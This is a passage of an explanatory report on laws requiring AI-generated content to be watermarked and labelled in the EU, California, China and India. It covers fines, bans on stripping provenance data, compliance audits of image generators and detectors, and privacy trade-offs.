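The widest gap concerns private individuals. According to the Commission's guidance, the AI Act does not cover someone who generates deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, unless they regularly earn money this way or do it as part of a business or freelance job. Someone who posts a fake picture of a flooded street for attention may therefore have no duty under the Act to label it, though other laws may punish fraud or defamation.

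### What the Code of Practice adds

In June 2026, the Commission published a Code of Practice that turns words like "robust" into more specific tasks. Signing is voluntary, but companies that use another approach must show that it works equally well, according to *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including 103 that signed the part for providers, according to a European Commission list (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the 103. xAI, Midjourney, Adobe and TikTok are not on the list. They still have to obey Article 50, and Adobe helped found C2PA, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a company doesn't want to mark its content.

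The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires most images, videos, sound recordings and PDFs to carry both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark. The marks and their detectors should still work after compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and, for text, after paraphrase and translation. Companies must also assess how well the marks resist deliberate removal and copying.

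The Code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against their own benchmarks and can choose whether to involve outside experts. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited often reported false results, and under the Code companies audit themselves. Regulators can demand the test records and access to the detector, which gives companies some reason to be honest.

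Signatories also promise to keep any recognisable metadata when a customer feeds a marked file into their system, and to forbid customers from intentionally removing it. Signatories may not sell or promote tools designed to defeat the marks. These promises bind only companies that have agreed to mark their content, so they don't cover a programmer who publishes a free watermark remover. The Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

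Each signatory must offer a free detector, though it may restrict a text detector to verified experts while the technology remains unreliable. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together in some way. This matters because checking a text with many separate detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose 100 companies each have a text detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing. If their errors are independent, a teacher who runs an honest student's essay through all of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one false alarm.

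The Code permits signposts, publicly readable signals in the content that show which detector to use. With a signpost, the teacher would need only one test. A shared website that runs every detector would also save the teacher time, but it would have to correct for the extra false alarms.

### How much the fines deter

In *AI Watermarking*, a review of US and EU labelling policy, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) expect AI companies to neglect labels without outside pressure, because labels may put customers off. Requiring labels from every company reduces the fear of losing customers, but only if breaking the rule costs a company more than it earns.

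The maximum EU fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

In the earlier example of two rival AI companies, one company earned $8 million a month more by not marking its text. If its monthly earnings of $113 million are all turnover, the maximum fine is about $41 million, or roughly five months of the extra earnings. If regulators took a year to act, the extra earnings would exceed even the maximum fine.

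Regulators can also order a company to correct the breach, which would end the advantage. The $8 million figure is based on many customers leaving over a mark, which Anthropic's experience gives little reason to expect. If few leave, a modest chance of a fine should be enough to deter a breach.

Before an amendment in September 2026, California's AI Transparency Act set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each day as a separate violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The table compares the penalty for a single violation lasting a year with the largest EU fine.

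| Company's yearly turnover | Largest EU fine | California penalty |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €60,000 | About $1.8 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | About $1.8 million |

California's penalty could bankrupt a small app developer but would have little effect on a large company unless a court counted many separate violations. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's size, so it is a more serious threat to the largest providers than California's.

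### California's rule against stripping

The California act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) says the timing was deliberate. The act requires AI companies to put hidden disclosures in their output and offer a free detector. These duties cover images, video and audio but not text, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*.

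At first the act applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment enacted on 30 September removed that threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Customers can therefore no longer avoid the rule by moving to a smaller service, if that service complies.

The California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, a 2025 amendment, also adds a rule for platforms that the EU's marking duty lacks. From 1 January 2027, a large platform may not "knowingly strip any system provenance data" that follows a widely adopted standard, as far as technically feasible. Platforms must also check the content they distribute for provenance data and show users what they find.

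The meaning of "knowingly" will probably cause disputes. A platform whose compression software deletes the manifest from every upload might say it never decided to strip anything, but a large platform would struggle to claim it doesn't know what its own software does. LinkedIn, which shows a "cr" pin but removes the manifest from the picture, may have to change that practice.

Indicator's audits suggested that platforms leave labels off mainly through neglect, because they lose almost nothing when a label is missing. A penalty of $1.8 million a year is small for such companies but more than enough to justify paying an engineer to repair an upload route. This rule may therefore increase label coverage more than a much larger fine on AI companies, whose marks are of little use to readers if platforms discard them.

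From 2028, cameras and other recording devices must include provenance data by default. The California State Assembly describes the overall plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. The plan responds to the main weakness of labelling only AI content, which is that people then trust unlabelled content more. But people keep phones and cameras for years, so genuine pictures without provenance data will remain common well after 2028.

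### Bans on removal in China and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a hidden mark in each file's metadata and add a visible label where content could mislead the public. Platforms must check the metadata and label the post as AI-generated if they find a mark. If they find none but the uploader declares AI use, they label the post as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader says nothing but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI content. A platform may therefore still label a post after someone has deleted the metadata.

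The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools or services for doing so. They forbid improper labelling that harms others' lawful interests, which seems to cover putting an AI mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. The Measures contain no scale of fines and leave penalties to other laws.

The *Southern Metropolis Daily* investigation found that platforms quickly labelled unaltered AI pictures, but according to its headline, people could erase the marks and get past the platforms for a few yuan, or roughly a dollar at most. Removal is evidently cheap despite the ban, so only the risk of punishment could deter people.

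India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and apply to realistic AI-generated images, sound and video. Services that create such content must label it clearly and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. They may not let users remove the label or the metadata. Large social platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated, use technical tools to check the answer and label the post. The government dropped its 2025 draft's requirement that a visible label cover at least 10% of an image.

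A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled AI content can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. Unlike a fine, that liability has no fixed limit. This gives platforms a strong reason to enforce labelling, but also a reason to label any content they are unsure about, much as California businesses put cancer warnings on many products that may not need them.

### Evidence on compliance

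Before the EU and California rules took effect, most image generators didn't mark their pictures. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used generators. They asked each for at least two pictures, usually an ordinary one of a PhD student and a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files for metadata and known watermarks.

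| Type of image generator | Tested | With a hidden mark or AI metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or site uses another company's model and says so | 15 | 6 |
| Open model or tool on the hosting site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App or site uses a model it doesn't name | 15 | 3 |

Of the 50, 19 had some mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. The researchers found no watermark in many apps that used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, even though those developers' own software can add one. They may have missed watermarks that companies kept secret, but the pattern suggests that marks often disappear between the developer of a model and the apps that use it.

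Nine generators added a visible mark, but five of them let users avoid it. Three of those five added it only in the free version. A company that sells an unmarked version profits from its customers' dislike of the mark, so it has little reason to make the mark hard to remove.

In August 2026, when the new duties began, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's original threshold. Seven appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. A negative result from a company's detector therefore doesn't rule out that company's generator as the source.

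The test took place within weeks of the start date, and most of the companies' existing systems still had until December to comply with the EU rule. But California's duty already applied, and companies had known about it since 2024.

National authorities do most of the enforcement in the EU, and the Commission's AI Office has a limited role. Regulators could not penalise providers of older systems under the marking rule until 2 December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will fine companies whose marks are missing, let alone those whose marks are weak.

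### Open models, foreign apps and anonymous users

Article 50 has no exemption for open-source systems. But Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that it applies to systems such as apps and websites, not to the model files behind them. Someone who downloads a model and runs it for private use has no duty to mark anything. Under the Code, open-source developers are expected only to tell users in the documentation that they shouldn't remove metadata marks.

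The original code for Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, added the watermark as a separate step, and users could turn it off by deleting a single line. Rijsbosch and colleagues would prefer developers to build watermarks into the model itself, so that users would have to work to remove them. Because a few developers supply most of the open image models, only a few companies would need to cooperate. Black Forest Labs has signed the Code, but Stability AI was not on the November list. Skilled users could still retrain a model to remove its watermark, and nobody can recall the unmarked models already downloaded.

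California's 2025 amendment instead regulates websites that let Californians download a system's source code or model weights, according to LexBlog. From 2027, such a site may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. Most people get open models from a few well-known sites, so this could make models that don't add disclosures harder to find, though not for anyone willing to use a foreign site or a file-sharing network.

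Legal duties are also hard to enforce against foreign apps. In the 2025 study, only 3 of the 40 generators outside Hugging Face came from a provider listed in an EU country. The AI Act covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their output, but an authority can't easily collect a fine from a developer with no European office or assets.

App stores could help, because they can remove an app wherever its developer is based. China's Measures require them to check an app's labelling arrangements before listing it. Article 50 does not require this of European app stores, and app stores have no control over websites.

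These gaps matter most for deliberate deception, because someone preparing a fake video of a politician can choose a model that doesn't mark its output or pay to have the mark removed. There is still a case for mandates, because they put marks on the work of millions of people who use popular tools and don't try to hide that they used AI. Most people won't install a model on their own computer to avoid a mark they may not know about.

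### Privacy and the power to punish

Laws that require provenance records in files and bar platforms from deleting them could also expose people's private information. Platforms strip metadata partly because it can reveal where someone lives. The filmmaker whose editing software added her name to every file would be in greater danger if websites had to keep everything the software recorded.

California's rule partly answers this privacy objection. It protects only "system provenance data", which the act defines as information that can't reasonably be associated with a particular user, so a platform can still delete a user's name. The EU Code also discourages companies from putting sensitive information in the metadata. Anthropic says its text watermark doesn't identify anyone either (Uuk 2026, *The Watermarking Era*).

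These are good answers to the claim that AI marks must identify people. They are less convincing for C2PA manifests, where one signature covers both the tool's name and the user's. A platform has to separate the two without making the record useless. Even details that name nobody can link one person's pictures to each other, as the Maryland researchers found with Google's phones. Platforms may find it easier to keep too much information or delete all of it.

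Detectors create a different risk, because a journalist who checks a leaked document may have to send it to an AI company. The Code requires signatories to delete the content immediately after the check and not to use it for other purposes, but the journalist has to trust them to comply.

Stronger privacy also makes it harder to punish people who strip marks. In China, a user can ask an AI service for content without a visible label, but must first accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of who received it for at least six months. The hidden metadata also includes a reference number for the content, and if that number survives, the authorities may be able to trace an unlabelled picture to the account that requested it. A European watermark that identifies only the company whose AI made the content protects dissidents and forgers alike, so European regulators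 will mostly have to enforce labelling through companies.
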